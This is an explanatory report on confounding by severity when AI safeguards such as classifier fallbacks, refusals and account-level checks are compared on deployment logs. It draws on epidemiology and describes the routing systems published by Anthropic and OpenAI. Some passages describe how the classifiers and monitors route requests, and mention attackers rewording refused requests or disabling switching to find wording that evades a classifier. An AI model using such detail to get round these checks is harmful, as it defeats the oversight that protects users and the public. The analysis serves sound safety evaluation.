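# Confounding by severity when AI safeguards are compared on deployment logs

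## The problem in medicine and the terms it supplies

Confounding by severity is a bias that occurs when the worst cases get the strongest treatment. Severity then affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome, so a treatment that helps can look useless or harmful. Epidemiologists met this problem in studies of drugs and medical procedures, and AI developers meet it when they apply different safeguards to different requests. A safeguard here means any measure a developer applies to a request or an account to reduce harm: a refusal, a block, a human review, or a fallback, in which a different and usually less capable model answers.

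Suppose a developer runs a stronger safeguard S and a weaker safeguard W, and wants to know whether S reduced harm compared with W. In a naive comparison, the developer uses the deployment log to count the harmful exchanges under each safeguard, divides by the number of requests, and compares the two rates. This would be fair if S and W had received similar requests. But if the router, the rule or classifier that decides which safeguard a request gets, sends riskier requests to S, then S can have the higher rate of harm simply because its requests were riskier.

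### The medical origin

The verb "confound" comes from a Latin word meaning "to pour together". *The history of confounding* (Vandenbroucke, 2002) traces its use in research design to the statistician R. A. Fisher, who in the 1930s deliberately mixed certain effects together to simplify agricultural experiments. In a 1959 paper on research design in sociology, Leslie Kish used the word for an unwelcome outside influence that the researcher has not controlled and cannot tell apart from the effect under study.

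The epidemiologist Olli Miettinen described the medical form of the problem in his 1983 paper *The need for randomization in the study of intended effects*. For example, doctors prescribe blood pressure drugs to prevent strokes. Among patients with high blood pressure, they are more likely to prescribe the drugs to those who seem in most danger because of their readings, symptoms or family history. Strokes can therefore be more common among patients who take the drugs than among those who don't, even though the drugs prevent strokes. Miettinen concluded that studies without random assignment can seldom measure a treatment's intended effects, meaning the benefits for which doctors prescribe it, because the reasons behind a prescription are usually too complex and subtle for a researcher to record and adjust for.

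Unintended effects are easier to study than intended ones. Vandenbroucke (2008), in *Observational Research, Randomised Trials, and Two Views of Medical Science*, gives the example of a rash after a first dose of the antibiotic ampicillin. The doctor cannot foresee the rash, so its risk does not affect the decision to prescribe, and records of routine care can show how often it happens. Intended effects are harder to study because doctors give more therapy to patients with a worse prognosis. Harm reduction is the intended effect of a safeguard, and a router that works on predicted harm likewise makes the use of the safeguard depend on the expected outcome. A slow reply caused by the fallback's servers would be closer to an unintended effect like the rash.

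Some epidemiologists were more hopeful about intended effects too. Psaty, Koepsell and colleagues (1999), in *Assessment and Control for Confounding by Indication in Observational Studies*, argued that the problem is conceptually the same as any other confounding and that the usual tools apply. They compared two kinds of blood pressure drug and found that users of calcium channel blockers had about 1.78 times the risk of a heart attack that users of beta-blockers had. Adjusting for existing cardiovascular disease lowered this figure to 1.59, and also adjusting for everything else on record lowered it only to 1.57. They then calculated that, to explain the remaining difference, an unrecorded factor present in 20% of patients would need to multiply the odds of a heart attack by about five and the odds of getting a calcium channel blocker by about four. Such a calculation replaces a vague worry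 with a specific claim that people can dispute. It is less reassuring when the choice of treatment closely follows risk, and a router's choices may follow risk much more closely than those of a doctor choosing between two similar drugs.

### Indication and severity

Doctors call the reason for a treatment its indication. The word can refer to having a condition at all or to how severe it is, and these two meanings produce somewhat different problems.

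*Confounding by indication*, from Catalog of Bias, describes an observational study that linked paracetamol in childhood with later asthma. Children get paracetamol because they have a fever or an infection, and that illness may itself be linked to later asthma, so it could explain the association.

Jaundice in newborns shows the other case. UCSF's *Alternatives to randomized trials for estimating treatment effects* (2017), a draft textbook chapter, reports on about 200,000 births at Kaiser Permanente, an American health system. Babies who had phototherapy (treatment with light) during their first hospital stay were 1.96 times as likely to return for phototherapy later as babies who had not, but the treated babies had started with worse jaundice. The researchers then looked only at the 30,497 newborns whose level of bilirubin, the pigment behind jaundice, was just below the threshold at which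 national guidelines recommended treatment. Among these babies the ratio was 0.36, suggesting that phototherapy prevented almost two thirds of the readmissions, and it fell further after adjustment for other factors.

Epidemiologists have never settled on one usage of "confounding by indication". In 1999 Salas, Hofman and Stricker published a paper whose subtitle presented the term as an example of varying terminology. Publications still differ on whether it includes severity. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked*, a guide for junior researchers, gives disease severity as an example of an indication that confounds. The scoping review *Bias in pharmacoepidemiologic studies using secondary health care databases* also places severity under confounding by indication, a bias that 38 of its 117 articles mention. Langan, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *The reporting of studies conducted using observational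 routinely collected health data statement*, instead list indication, contraindication and disease severity separately as things authors should discuss when they interpret their results.

The distinction between confounding by indication and confounding by severity matters because the same remedy does not work for both. One common remedy is the active comparator, in which the researcher compares two treatments that doctors give for the same condition instead of comparing treated with untreated patients. *Core concepts in pharmacoepidemiology* (2022) recommends this where the indication is hard to measure, since everyone in the study then has it. But Psaty and colleagues point out that confounding can still occur if one group is more severely ill. Confounding by severity disappears only where the indication has no degrees. For instance, every Rh-negative mother with an Rh-positive baby needs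 the same injection to prevent sensitisation, so mothers who received it and mothers who did not had equal reason to get it.

The severity sense fits safeguards better. A comparison of S with W among flagged requests is already an active comparator design, since every request in it set off the flag. The requests may still differ in how dangerous they were. A flag for questions about toxic chemicals may cover both a student's homework and a serious attempt to make a weapon, and a router that uses a risk score will tend to send the two to different safeguards.

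Severity here means how likely and how serious the harm from a request would be under a fixed safeguard, before any router has acted. If the definition depended on the routing, a dangerous request that S made harmless would count as mild, which would hide the safeguard's success.

### The causal terms

An invented log of 100,000 requests illustrates the remaining terms. In it, S is a fallback to a less capable model, and W leaves the request with the usual model and its ordinary refusals. The requests have only two levels of severity.

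| Severity (invented log) | Requests | Sent to S | Sent to W | Harm rate under S | Harm rate under W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 4% | 10% |
| Ordinary | 90,000 | 2,000 | 88,000 | 0.05% | 0.1% |

A potential outcome is what would happen to a request under a given safeguard, whether or not the request received it. Say a user asks for help with malicious code, the usual model answers, and the code works. Had the fallback answered, the code might have failed. The request would then have two potential outcomes, harm under W and no harm under S, but the log would hold only the first. Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* takes this approach from the statistician Donald Rubin and uses it to examine what other writers had said about causation. The last two columns of the table give potential outcomes as rates for all requests at each level of severity, including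 requests that received the other safeguard. No real log could supply these rates directly.

The average effect is the mean difference in outcome between giving every request one safeguard and giving every request the other. If W handled every request in the invented log, 1,090 exchanges would be harmful (1,000 from the high-severity requests and 90 from the rest). If S handled them all, 445 would be harmful. The average effect of using S instead of W is therefore 645 fewer harmful exchanges per 100,000 requests, or about 6 fewer per 1,000.

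The effect on the treated is the same difference, averaged only over the requests that received the safeguard under study. S received 10,000 requests, and 321 of them ended in harm. Under W, the same requests would have produced 802 harmful exchanges. The effect on the treated is thus 481 fewer harmful exchanges per 10,000 requests, or about 48 fewer per 1,000. A developer considering whether to switch the fallback off needs this figure, while one considering whether to extend it to all traffic needs the average effect over all requests. If an analysis does not specify which effect it estimates, its result can be wrong by a factor of about seven even without bias.

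The naive comparison gives neither of them. It compares the 3.21% harm rate under S with the 0.32% rate under W (288 harmful exchanges in 90,000 requests). The fallback looks ten times worse than the usual model, although in this log it lowers the rate of harm at both levels of severity.

In *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference*, Greenland, Robins and Pearl (1999) treat confounding through a counterfactual model, which considers what would have happened under the other treatment. In the naive comparison, the developer uses the 0.32% to estimate the rate that the requests sent to S would have had under W. Their true rate under W is 8.02%, and the difference between the two rates is the confounding.

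A confounder is a factor that is associated with both the treatment and the outcome and is not a consequence of the treatment. In the invented log, severity is a confounder. The amount of technical detail in the reply may also be associated with both the safeguard and the harm, but it is not a confounder because the safeguard affects it. A fallback may prevent harm by giving vaguer answers, and an analyst who adjusted for detail would then remove part of the effect the developer wants to measure. Jepsen, Johnsen and colleagues (2004), in *Interpretation of observational studies*, make the same point about cholesterol in a study of obesity and heart disease: obesity may raise cholesterol, so cholesterol is a step on the way to the disease and researchers should not treat it as a confounder.

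Propensity is the probability that a request with given recorded features gets a given safeguard. If the invented log records severity, the propensity for S is four in five for a high-severity request and one in 45 for an ordinary one. Propensity is useful because bad outcomes are often rare. UCSF cites a rule of thumb that a model of the outcome needs at least ten bad outcomes for each factor in it. With 1,000 patients and 30 deaths, a researcher could adjust for only about two factors besides the treatment. If 300 of those patients had the treatment, a model of who gets treated could include many more factors, because there are ten times as many treated patients as deaths.

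These propensities also show why the calculation by Psaty and colleagues may not reassure a developer. To explain away their result, an unrecorded factor would have had to multiply the odds of treatment by about four. In the invented log, high severity multiplies the odds of getting S by 176. A developer who records severity well can adjust for most of that, but even a small unrecorded part could change the odds of treatment more than a factor plausibly would in the choice between two blood pressure drugs.

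Overlap is the condition that every kind of request has some chance of getting either safeguard. Platt, Delaney and Suissa (2012), in *The positivity assumption and marginal structural models*, discuss warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause bleeding. Patients at high risk of bleeding are unlikely to get it, so the records contain little evidence of what it does to them. The invented log has overlap, since 2,000 of the 10,000 high-severity requests went to W. If the router had sent all 10,000 to S, the log would not show how they fare under W, and any estimate of the effect of S on them would have to be extrapolated from milder requests. Estimating the effect on the treated requires less overlap than estimating the average effect. There must be requests under W that resemble those under S, but some kinds of request can go only to W.

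### Why random assignment works

Adjustment can only account for factors that were recorded. Jepsen and colleagues imagine a group of 74-year-old women who all have diabetes, a recent heart attack, and the same cholesterol and blood pressure. Doctors will still have reasons to give a drug to some of them and not others, and those reasons may be related to how each woman would have fared regardless of the drug. Similarly, two requests in a deployment log could have the same risk score, but a reviewer might have escalated only one because of something in the user's earlier messages that the analyst's data do not include.

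Random assignment breaks the link between the reasons for a treatment and the treatment given. Suppose the developer drew 10,000 requests by lot from the invented log and gave them S. About 1,000 would be of high severity, compared with the 8,000 the router sent, and in 95 draws out of 100 the number would fall within about 60 of 1,000. The same applies to the user's intent, the wording of the request and any other trait that existed beforehand, recorded or not, because the draw does not depend on any of them. A single draw can still be uneven, and Vandenbroucke's history recalls a diabetes trial from around 1970 in which one group happened to start with a better prognosis. Senn (2020), in *Randomisation is not about balance, nor about homogeneity but about randomness*, therefore objects to the common claim that randomisation spreads all other differences evenly between the groups. It does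 guarantee that the remaining differences are due to chance. These tend to shrink as the sample grows, and the confidence interval around the result already allows for them. A larger log does not correct the naive comparison. With ten times as many requests and the same router, the fallback would still look ten times worse, and the confidence interval around that wrong answer would be narrower.

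## How AI developers assign safeguards by risk

In the invented log, a simple router sends most high-severity requests to the fallback and leaves most others with the usual model. Real routers are more complicated, and an analyst needs to know their rules to judge whether the requests under two safeguards are comparable. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have both published fairly detailed descriptions of theirs. Both companies estimate the risk of a request or an account and apply stronger safeguards where the estimate is higher, so a naive comparison of their routes would probably be confounded by severity.

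### Fallbacks on Claude models

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model it considered capable enough in cybersecurity and biology to help attackers cause serious damage. Anthropic protected it with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect possible misuse. When a classifier flagged a request about one of these subjects, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic tuned the classifiers to be cautious, knowing they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

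The router on a later model, Claude Opus 5, works in two stages, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. A probe examines the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) on every request. If the probe flags something, a second model judges the input and the output. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, which also covers the newer Opus 5.5, says the checks cover everything the model reads, including memory, files, web search results and content from connected services. Text that the user didn't write can therefore trigger a fallback.

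How a flagged request is handled depends on its subject and on the model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* gives the rules for Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. The table compares them with the rules for the Opus models, as of September 2026. "Dual-use" requests could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and "distillation" means trying to extract a model's reasoning or abilities, for instance to train a competing model.

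| Subject of the request | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 answers | No fallback | Opus 5 answers |
| Some work on developing frontier language models | An Opus model answers | No fallback | Opus 5 answers |
| Distillation | An Opus model answers | Outright block | Outright block |

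The word "fallback" covers several different treatments. Opus 5 is the fallback for biology requests on Fable 5, and cyber requests on Opus 5 can fall back to Opus 4.8. The fallback model also has its own safety systems, which may block a request that the first model's classifiers flagged. An analyst who pools these cases would estimate the effect of a mixture of safeguards.

After classifiers flag a message in Anthropic's own apps, the model picker stays on the less capable model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. If the user switches back while the flagged message is still in the conversation, the classifiers may flag it again. One risky message can therefore send many harmless follow-up messages to the less capable model.

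Customers who use Claude through the API, the interface for building it into other software, must configure the fallback themselves. Until they do, a flagged request produces a refusal. The same message could therefore receive a fallback answer in the app and a refusal through the API, even if both users had the same intentions.

Anthropic also says it is factoring "account trust signals" into its work to block fewer legitimate requests on the Opus models. It doesn't list these signals or say how much weight they carry. If they affect the classifier's decision, two users who send identical text could get different safeguards.

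### Cybersecurity requests at OpenAI

OpenAI introduced a similar fallback in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a monitor with two tiers. A fast classifier first checks whether the content concerns cybersecurity, and OpenAI set its threshold to catch at least 90% of such content in a sample resembling real traffic. Anything it catches goes to a slower reasoning model, which classifies it as low-risk dual-use, high-risk dual-use or plainly harmful. OpenAI used the results to route some high-risk traffic to a less capable model and to track risk by account, with a system of strikes and expert review.

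To test the second tier, cybersecurity experts labelled a deliberately difficult set of examples. The reasoning model flagged 77.8% of the risky user prompts (its recall), but only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged were risky (its precision). For the replies, recall was 88.8% and precision was 24.1%. The router in the invented log has 80% recall and 80% precision, because it sent 8,000 of the 10,000 high-severity requests to the fallback, along with 2,000 other requests. Precision may differ between ordinary traffic and hard examples, but a real fallback route could well contain a larger share of harmless requests than the invented one.

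According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, GPT-5.2 answered the rerouted requests. The checks initially applied to whole accounts, and affected users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity. OpenAI planned to move to request-level checks in most cases. This matters for the comparison because an account-level rule can send a harmless request to the fallback model because of the user's earlier activity.

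OpenAI's later models have other safeguards, and it is unclear whether the rerouting to GPT-5.2 still operates. In June 2026, OpenAI's help article *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* described additional automated checks for some GPT-5.6 models that could delay or withhold an answer. The checks ran when a request or response looked risky, or when an account had recently sent many risky-looking requests. In the second case, they could temporarily apply to every request from the account, whatever its subject. Users could choose to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that was exempt from the checks. The July version of the article no longer includes the passages about account-level checks and the faster model, but this doesn't establish that OpenAI stopped using either.

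According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI may suspend API access to its specialised cyber models, GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, while it reviews suspicious activity that passes certain thresholds. Users can appeal if they need access back before a seven-day period ends. If a business attaches a separate identifier to each person it serves, OpenAI may suspend only the person concerned, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access, including people whose own requests were harmless.

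GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model since September 2026, also has safeguards that vary by account. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that for accounts OpenAI assesses as higher risk, the model refuses a broader range of cyber requests and the monitoring covers more context, including other conversations. A separate monitor looks for unauthorised actions by the model. If this monitor pauses a task, users of ChatGPT or of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, may have to review the action before continuing, while on the API the task stops.

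### Sensitive conversations in ChatGPT

OpenAI also routes some conversations because the user may be in distress. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025), OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had selected. Its main example was conversations that show signs of acute distress. OpenAI's tests found that reasoning models, which spend longer working through a problem before answering, followed safety guidelines more consistently.

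The company was testing the system by the end of that month. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system routed each message separately, that the switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked. In Anthropic's apps, by contrast, later messages stay on the new model by default after a fallback. A single ChatGPT conversation could switch between models several times, and the user's state at the end could reflect answers from both.

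OpenAI's stronger safeguard is a model that spends more time on its answer, whereas on Claude it is a less capable model. Confounding by severity can still arise because OpenAI's router selects people in greater distress for this model. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had rerouted sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. It is unclear how far the router still works as Turley described it, because the detailed descriptions date from autumn 2025 and OpenAI has since replaced its main models.

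### Fewer restrictions for verified users

Both companies relax some safeguards for people whose identity and purpose they have checked. OpenAI began such a programme in February 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026) because defenders and attackers often need the same help. For example, a request to find vulnerabilities in code could come from its owner or someone planning to exploit them.

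By May the programme had three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how each handles the same requests. If an ordinary user of GPT-5.5 asks for a working demonstration of a published software flaw, the system flags or declines the request, but a verified defender using the same model gets the demonstration. If the user then asks to run it against a live address, GPT-5.5 declines even for verified defenders, while GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is open only to a smaller group, carries it out. OpenAI has since tied approval more closely to a particular person or service, project, model and product.

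Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program for defensive security work and a Life Sciences Verification Program for biology. Enterprises and researchers in the cyber programme can use a version of Opus 5 with fewer restrictions, though the programme did not yet include Opus 5.5 in September. Anthropic has also given selected users access to Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with some safeguards lifted.

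Mythos 5 and Fable 5 differ mainly in their safeguards, but their users also differ, because Anthropic chose the Mythos users on the basis of trust. A vetted security team asking for an exploit is less likely to misuse it than a stranger who types the same words, so the two requests differ in severity even if their text is identical. If Mythos 5 had a low rate of harm, this might reflect its users rather than the effect of removing the safeguards.

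### What the logs contain and omit

An API customer's records contain less than the developer's. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) describes what the API returned at Fable 5's launch if a classifier blocked a request and no fallback took over. The customer received a refusal and usually a category, such as cybersecurity or biology. The response format described has no risk score, so a customer could tell that a request had crossed the threshold, but not by how much, or how close unflagged requests had come to it.

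Identifying which route a request took requires some care. When a request switches models, the response normally carries a marker at the point of the switch, but later turns in the same conversation go straight to the fallback and carry no marker. Bricken and colleagues advise customers to use the usage record, which lists the models that handled each turn. Suppose that 4,000 of the 10,000 fallback requests in the invented log were follow-up turns. An analyst who relied on the marker would wrongly count those 4,000 under the usual model.

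Some exchanges also involve both models. If a classifier interrupts Fable 5 partway through an answer, the fallback model can continue from the text already written. In a session with several AI agents, only the agent that triggered the classifier moves to the fallback, and the others stay on Fable 5. The analyst then has to decide whether to compare messages, conversations or whole sessions, and which model to attribute a mixed result to.

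The developer has more information, but an internal analysis may still use a simplified extract. A table of prompts, routes and outcomes could omit the file that triggered the classifier, the user's earlier conversations or the account's verification status. If an omitted factor affected both the routing and the chance of harm, it becomes hidden severity, the part of severity missing from the log used in the analysis.

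Data retention rules also leave gaps in the logs. At launch, Anthropic required all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to be kept for 30 days, then deleted in almost all cases. It had no such requirement for general access to Opus 5. According to *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic offers eligible customers of that model zero data retention until a system that stores the data in infrastructure the customer controls becomes available. Some Fable 5.1 exchanges will therefore be unavailable for a central analysis.

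OpenAI runs additional request-level checks on its cyber models for API organisations with zero data retention. These checks can return an error in the middle of an answer. Because these organisations leave less data behind, a comparison based on retained exchanges could largely miss them.

### Thresholds, rule changes and user choices

Several of these routers act when a risk estimate crosses a threshold. Anthropic illustrates its biology classifier with a boundary between allowed and blocked content, placed so that the classifier also blocks a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests. Requests just above and just below such a threshold may be similar enough to compare, an approach that a later section examines. Farther from a strict threshold, there may be no overlap, meaning no similar requests that received different safeguards, because every request well above the threshold gets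 the same one.

In practice some overlap remains, because classifiers miss some risky requests and verified users can get answers that others cannot. In the invented log, 2,000 high-severity requests stayed with the usual model. If they stayed there because users had disguised them well, or because Anthropic or OpenAI had vetted the users, they would be poor evidence of how the other 8,000 would have fared without the fallback.

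Developers also change which requests trigger a safeguard. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the rules behind the classifier, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained it. The new version went live on Anthropic's own platforms on 6 August 2026, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services to follow. Until they did, the same biology question could be routed differently on different platforms. The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* notes that Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time, so even benchmark scores for the protected model describe a system that can change. An analyst who pools months of logs would need to record which version of the router handled each request.

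Users also have some control over the route. On Claude, they can turn off automatic switching, so a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. They can then edit the message and retry, or send it to a less capable model themselves. In the log, a message they redirect might look like an ordinary request from someone who preferred the less capable model all along. Retries also create linked log entries, which are a problem for randomised trials too.

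Users probably don't decide at random whether to turn off automatic switching. A security researcher might turn it off because of frequent false alarms, and an attacker might do so to find out which wording gets past the classifier. Their requests may differ from those of people who keep the default, and the log may not show which kind of user turned switching off.

### Published figures on traffic and harm

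The companies have published some figures on how often the safeguards intervene, but in different units. WinBuzzer (2026) gives the earliest estimate for the frontier-development safeguard on Fable 5 and reports that Anthropic at first applied this restriction invisibly and later made it visible. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* gives the Opus 5 figure.

| Date | Safeguard | Published figure |
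|---|---|---|
| February 2026 onwards | GPT-5.3-Codex, cyber rerouting | "Very small portion" of traffic expected |
| June 2026 | Fable 5, all fallbacks | Under 5% of sessions on average |
| June 2026 | Fable 5, frontier-development restriction | About 0.03% of traffic, estimated |
| July 2026 | Opus 5, cyber classifiers | About 85% fewer interventions than on Fable 5, expected |
| August 2026 | Fable 5, biology fallbacks | About 85% fewer than before the update, in testing |
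| September 2026 | Fable 5.1, cyber safeguards | 60% fewer false positives than before |

Converting 5% of sessions into a share of requests requires knowing how many requests each session contained and how long the fallback lasted. The percentage reductions also lack a published starting rate for biology or cybersecurity alone. An average can hide large differences between users, and Anthropic tells people who do routine cybersecurity work on Fable 5 to expect high fallback rates.

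OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often sensitive topics occur in ChatGPT messages, not how often the router acts. In October 2025, about 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.05% contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.03% suggested heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The categories overlap, and OpenAI did not report what share of messages it rerouted.

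None of the publications described here gives harm rates by route or reports a randomised comparison of routes. The companies may have published such results elsewhere or hold them internally. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that responses falling short of its guidelines had become 65% to 80% less common across several mental health areas. But OpenAI both updated the model and rerouted conversations over that period, so the before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of the routing.

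Two other published results, both from OpenAI, compare models under test conditions without the router, so they provide little evidence about live traffic. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. For the August update to Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the new biology classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research content, but gave no harm rate for the requests that Fable 5 now answered or for those that still went to Opus 5.

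## How routing by risk distorts the comparison

Even if Anthropic or OpenAI published harm rates by route, simply comparing the rates for the stronger safeguard S and the weaker safeguard W would mix the effect of S with the difference in risk between the requests routed to each. Some algebra separates the two and shows which figure is missing from the log.

### The bias identity

Let Y be 1 if an exchange is harmful and 0 if it isn't, so the average of Y over a group of requests is the group's harm rate. Each request has two potential outcomes, Y(S) and Y(W). Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, use this notation for routers that choose between language models to balance quality against cost. They point out that if the router gives harder queries to a larger model, that model may appear to perform worse in a naive comparison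 of the logs.

A request sent to S reveals its Y(S), and a request sent to W reveals its Y(W). The naive difference is therefore:

> average Y(S) among requests sent to S − average Y(W) among requests sent to W

Now take the harm rate that the requests sent to S would have had under W. Subtracting this rate and adding it back leaves the total unchanged, but the terms now form two pairs:

> naive difference = (average Y(S) among requests sent to S − average Y(W) among requests sent to S) + (average Y(W) among requests sent to S − average Y(W) among requests sent to W)

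The first pair is the effect on the treated, which compares averages for the same requests under different safeguards. The second pair is the selection term. It compares different requests under the same safeguard, so it measures how much riskier the requests sent to S were to begin with. This term is positive under routing by severity and zero, apart from chance, under random assignment.

Both pairs include the harm rate that requests sent to S would have had under W. The log cannot contain this rate because those requests never went to W. A developer who looks only at raw rates therefore sees only the sum of the two parts.

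The identity holds for any router. It assumes only that each logged outcome is the request's potential outcome under the safeguard it received, whatever happened to other requests. Retries can break this assumption. If S refuses an attacker's request, and the attacker rewords it and succeeds under W, S has influenced an outcome logged against W.

### The invented log worked through

The invented log has slightly different figures from here on. S now halves the harm rate at both severity levels, and the router sends S 80% of high-severity requests and 5% of ordinary ones.

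| Severity (invented log) | Requests | Sent to S | Sent to W | Harm rate under S | Harm rate under W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 5% | 10% |
| Ordinary | 90,000 | 4,500 | 85,500 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

S handles 12,500 requests, and on average about 405 of them (3.24%) end in harm. W handles 87,500, and 371 of them (0.42%) end in harm. The raw harm rate for S is 7.6 times the rate for W, even though S halves harm among both high-severity and ordinary requests. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

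Under W, the 12,500 requests sent to S would have produced 809 harmful exchanges, a rate of 6.47%. S halves this to 3.24%, so the effect on the treated is −3.24 percentage points. The selection term is the difference between 6.47% and the 0.42% rate among requests sent to W, or +6.05 points. The two terms add up to the naive difference of +2.81 points.

The error is smaller if the developer wants the average effect over all requests. If S handled every request, 0.59% of exchanges would be harmful, compared with 1.18% if W did. The average effect is therefore −0.59 percentage points, much smaller than the effect on the treated because most requests carry little risk for S to remove. The naive difference has the wrong sign in both cases, and it differs from the effect on the treated by 6.05 points and from the average effect by 3.40 points.

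The identity can also be written in ratios. The requests sent to S were 15.3 times as risky as those sent to W (6.47% against 0.42%), and S halved their risk, so the raw ratio is half of 15.3, or about 7.6. If a developer finds a raw ratio of 7.6 in a real log, then S reduced harm among the requests it handled if those requests were more than 7.6 times as risky as the others, and increased harm if they were less risky than that. The developer can't tell which is true from the raw rates alone, but may have other evidence about how sharply the router separates dangerous requests from ordinary ones.

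### What makes the bias larger or smaller

With only two levels of severity, the selection term is the product of two differences. High-severity requests make up 64% of the traffic sent to S and 2.3% of the traffic sent to W, a difference of 61.7 percentage points. Under W, a high-severity request is 9.8 points more likely to end in harm than an ordinary one. The selection term is therefore 0.617 × 9.8 = 6.05 points. It grows if the router separates the two kinds of request more sharply or if the harm gap under W widens, but it cannot exceed that gap.

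The table changes one feature of the invented log at a time. Rates are percentages, and the last three columns are in percentage points.

| Change to the invented log | Raw rate, S | Raw rate, W | Effect on the treated | Selection term | Naive difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.24 | 0.42 | −3.24 | +6.05 | +2.81 |
| S gets 12.5% of both kinds | 0.59 | 1.18 | −0.59 | 0 | −0.59 |
| S gets 40% of high-severity, 10% of ordinary | 1.61 | 0.88 | −1.61 | +2.34 | +0.73 |
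| S gets 95% of high-severity, 2% of ordinary | 4.22 | 0.26 | −4.22 | +8.18 | +3.96 |
| High-severity harm under W is 25% | 8.04 | 0.77 | −8.04 | +15.31 | +7.27 |
| Only 1,000 requests are high-severity | 0.78 | 0.22 | −0.78 | +1.34 | +0.56 |
| S prevents 10% of harm | 5.82 | 0.42 | −0.65 | +6.05 | +5.40 |
| S prevents 95% of harm | 0.32 | 0.42 | −6.15 | +6.05 | −0.10 |

Even imprecise routing can reverse the result. A router that sends S 40% of high-severity requests and 10% of ordinary ones misses most of the high-severity requests, yet S still looks almost twice as harmful as W. The reversal can also persist when most of the requests sent to S are harmless. With only 1,000 high-severity requests in the log, they make up 14% of the traffic sent to S, and S's raw rate is still 3.5 times W's. This case matters because the published figures for OpenAI's cybersecurity monitor suggest that a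 real route may contain many false alarms.

The selection term describes harm under W alone, so it stays the same when the safeguard is weaker. But a weaker safeguard prevents less harm to offset that term, so the naive difference grows. In the invented log, S would have to prevent more than 93% of the harm among its requests to match the raw rate for W. Even a safeguard that prevents 95% looks only slightly better than W, and a developer might reasonably decide that such a small advantage doesn't justify the cost and annoyance of the fallback.

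Improving the router can reduce total harm while raising the raw harm rate for S, the stronger safeguard. Suppose the developer retrains the router so that S gets 95% of high-severity requests instead of 80%, and 2% of ordinary requests instead of 5%. The number of harmful exchanges falls from about 776 to about 703, because S now handles more of the high-severity requests. But those requests also make up a larger share of S's traffic, so its raw rate rises from 3.24% to 4.22%, and a dashboard that tracked harm by route would show S getting worse.

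### When the bias flatters a safeguard

The selection term is negative when the safeguard under study gets the less risky requests, as can happen with a permissive route for verified users. In another invented example, requests from verified users would end in harm 0.05% of the time under the ordinary safeguard, and requests from everyone else 0.5% of the time. The permissive route doubles the risk of any request sent through it, so its raw harm rate is 0.1%, against 0.5% for the ordinary route. The permissive route increases harm among its users by 0.05 percentage points, but a selection term of −0.45 points makes it look five times safer. If the developer therefore opened the route to everybody, the harm rate among unverified users would rise from 0.5% to 1%.

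A stronger treatment can appear more effective in the same way. Stanford HAI's article *Using Clinical Text to Combat Selection Bias in Medical Research* (2021) describes a 2015 study of medical records in which men with prostate cancer survived longer after surgery than after radiation. A later randomised trial found no difference in survival. One hypothesis is that doctors had offered surgery to younger or healthier men, who were more likely to recover from the operation.

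The article also describes a case with the opposite bias. When Jiaming Zeng and her colleagues analysed records of prostate cancer patients at Stanford, those treated with surgery did somewhat worse than those treated with radiation or monitoring. The notes of surgical patients with poor outcomes often contained the words "bladder" and "urothelial". Doctors tend to choose surgery for patients who also have bladder or urothelial cancer, which responds poorly to radiation, and these patients are likely to be older and to have other illnesses. Adjusting for the words brought the survival rates closer together, as the trial would predict. Confounding had therefore biased the comparison of surgery with radiation in opposite directions in two sets of records. An analyst who knows only that one safeguard is stronger cannot infer the direction of the bias, because it depends on who got the safeguard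 and why.

For example, a developer might offer business customers an optional stricter filter. If the companies that turned it on were careful ones with low-risk uses, filtered traffic would have a low raw rate of harm even if the filter prevented nothing.

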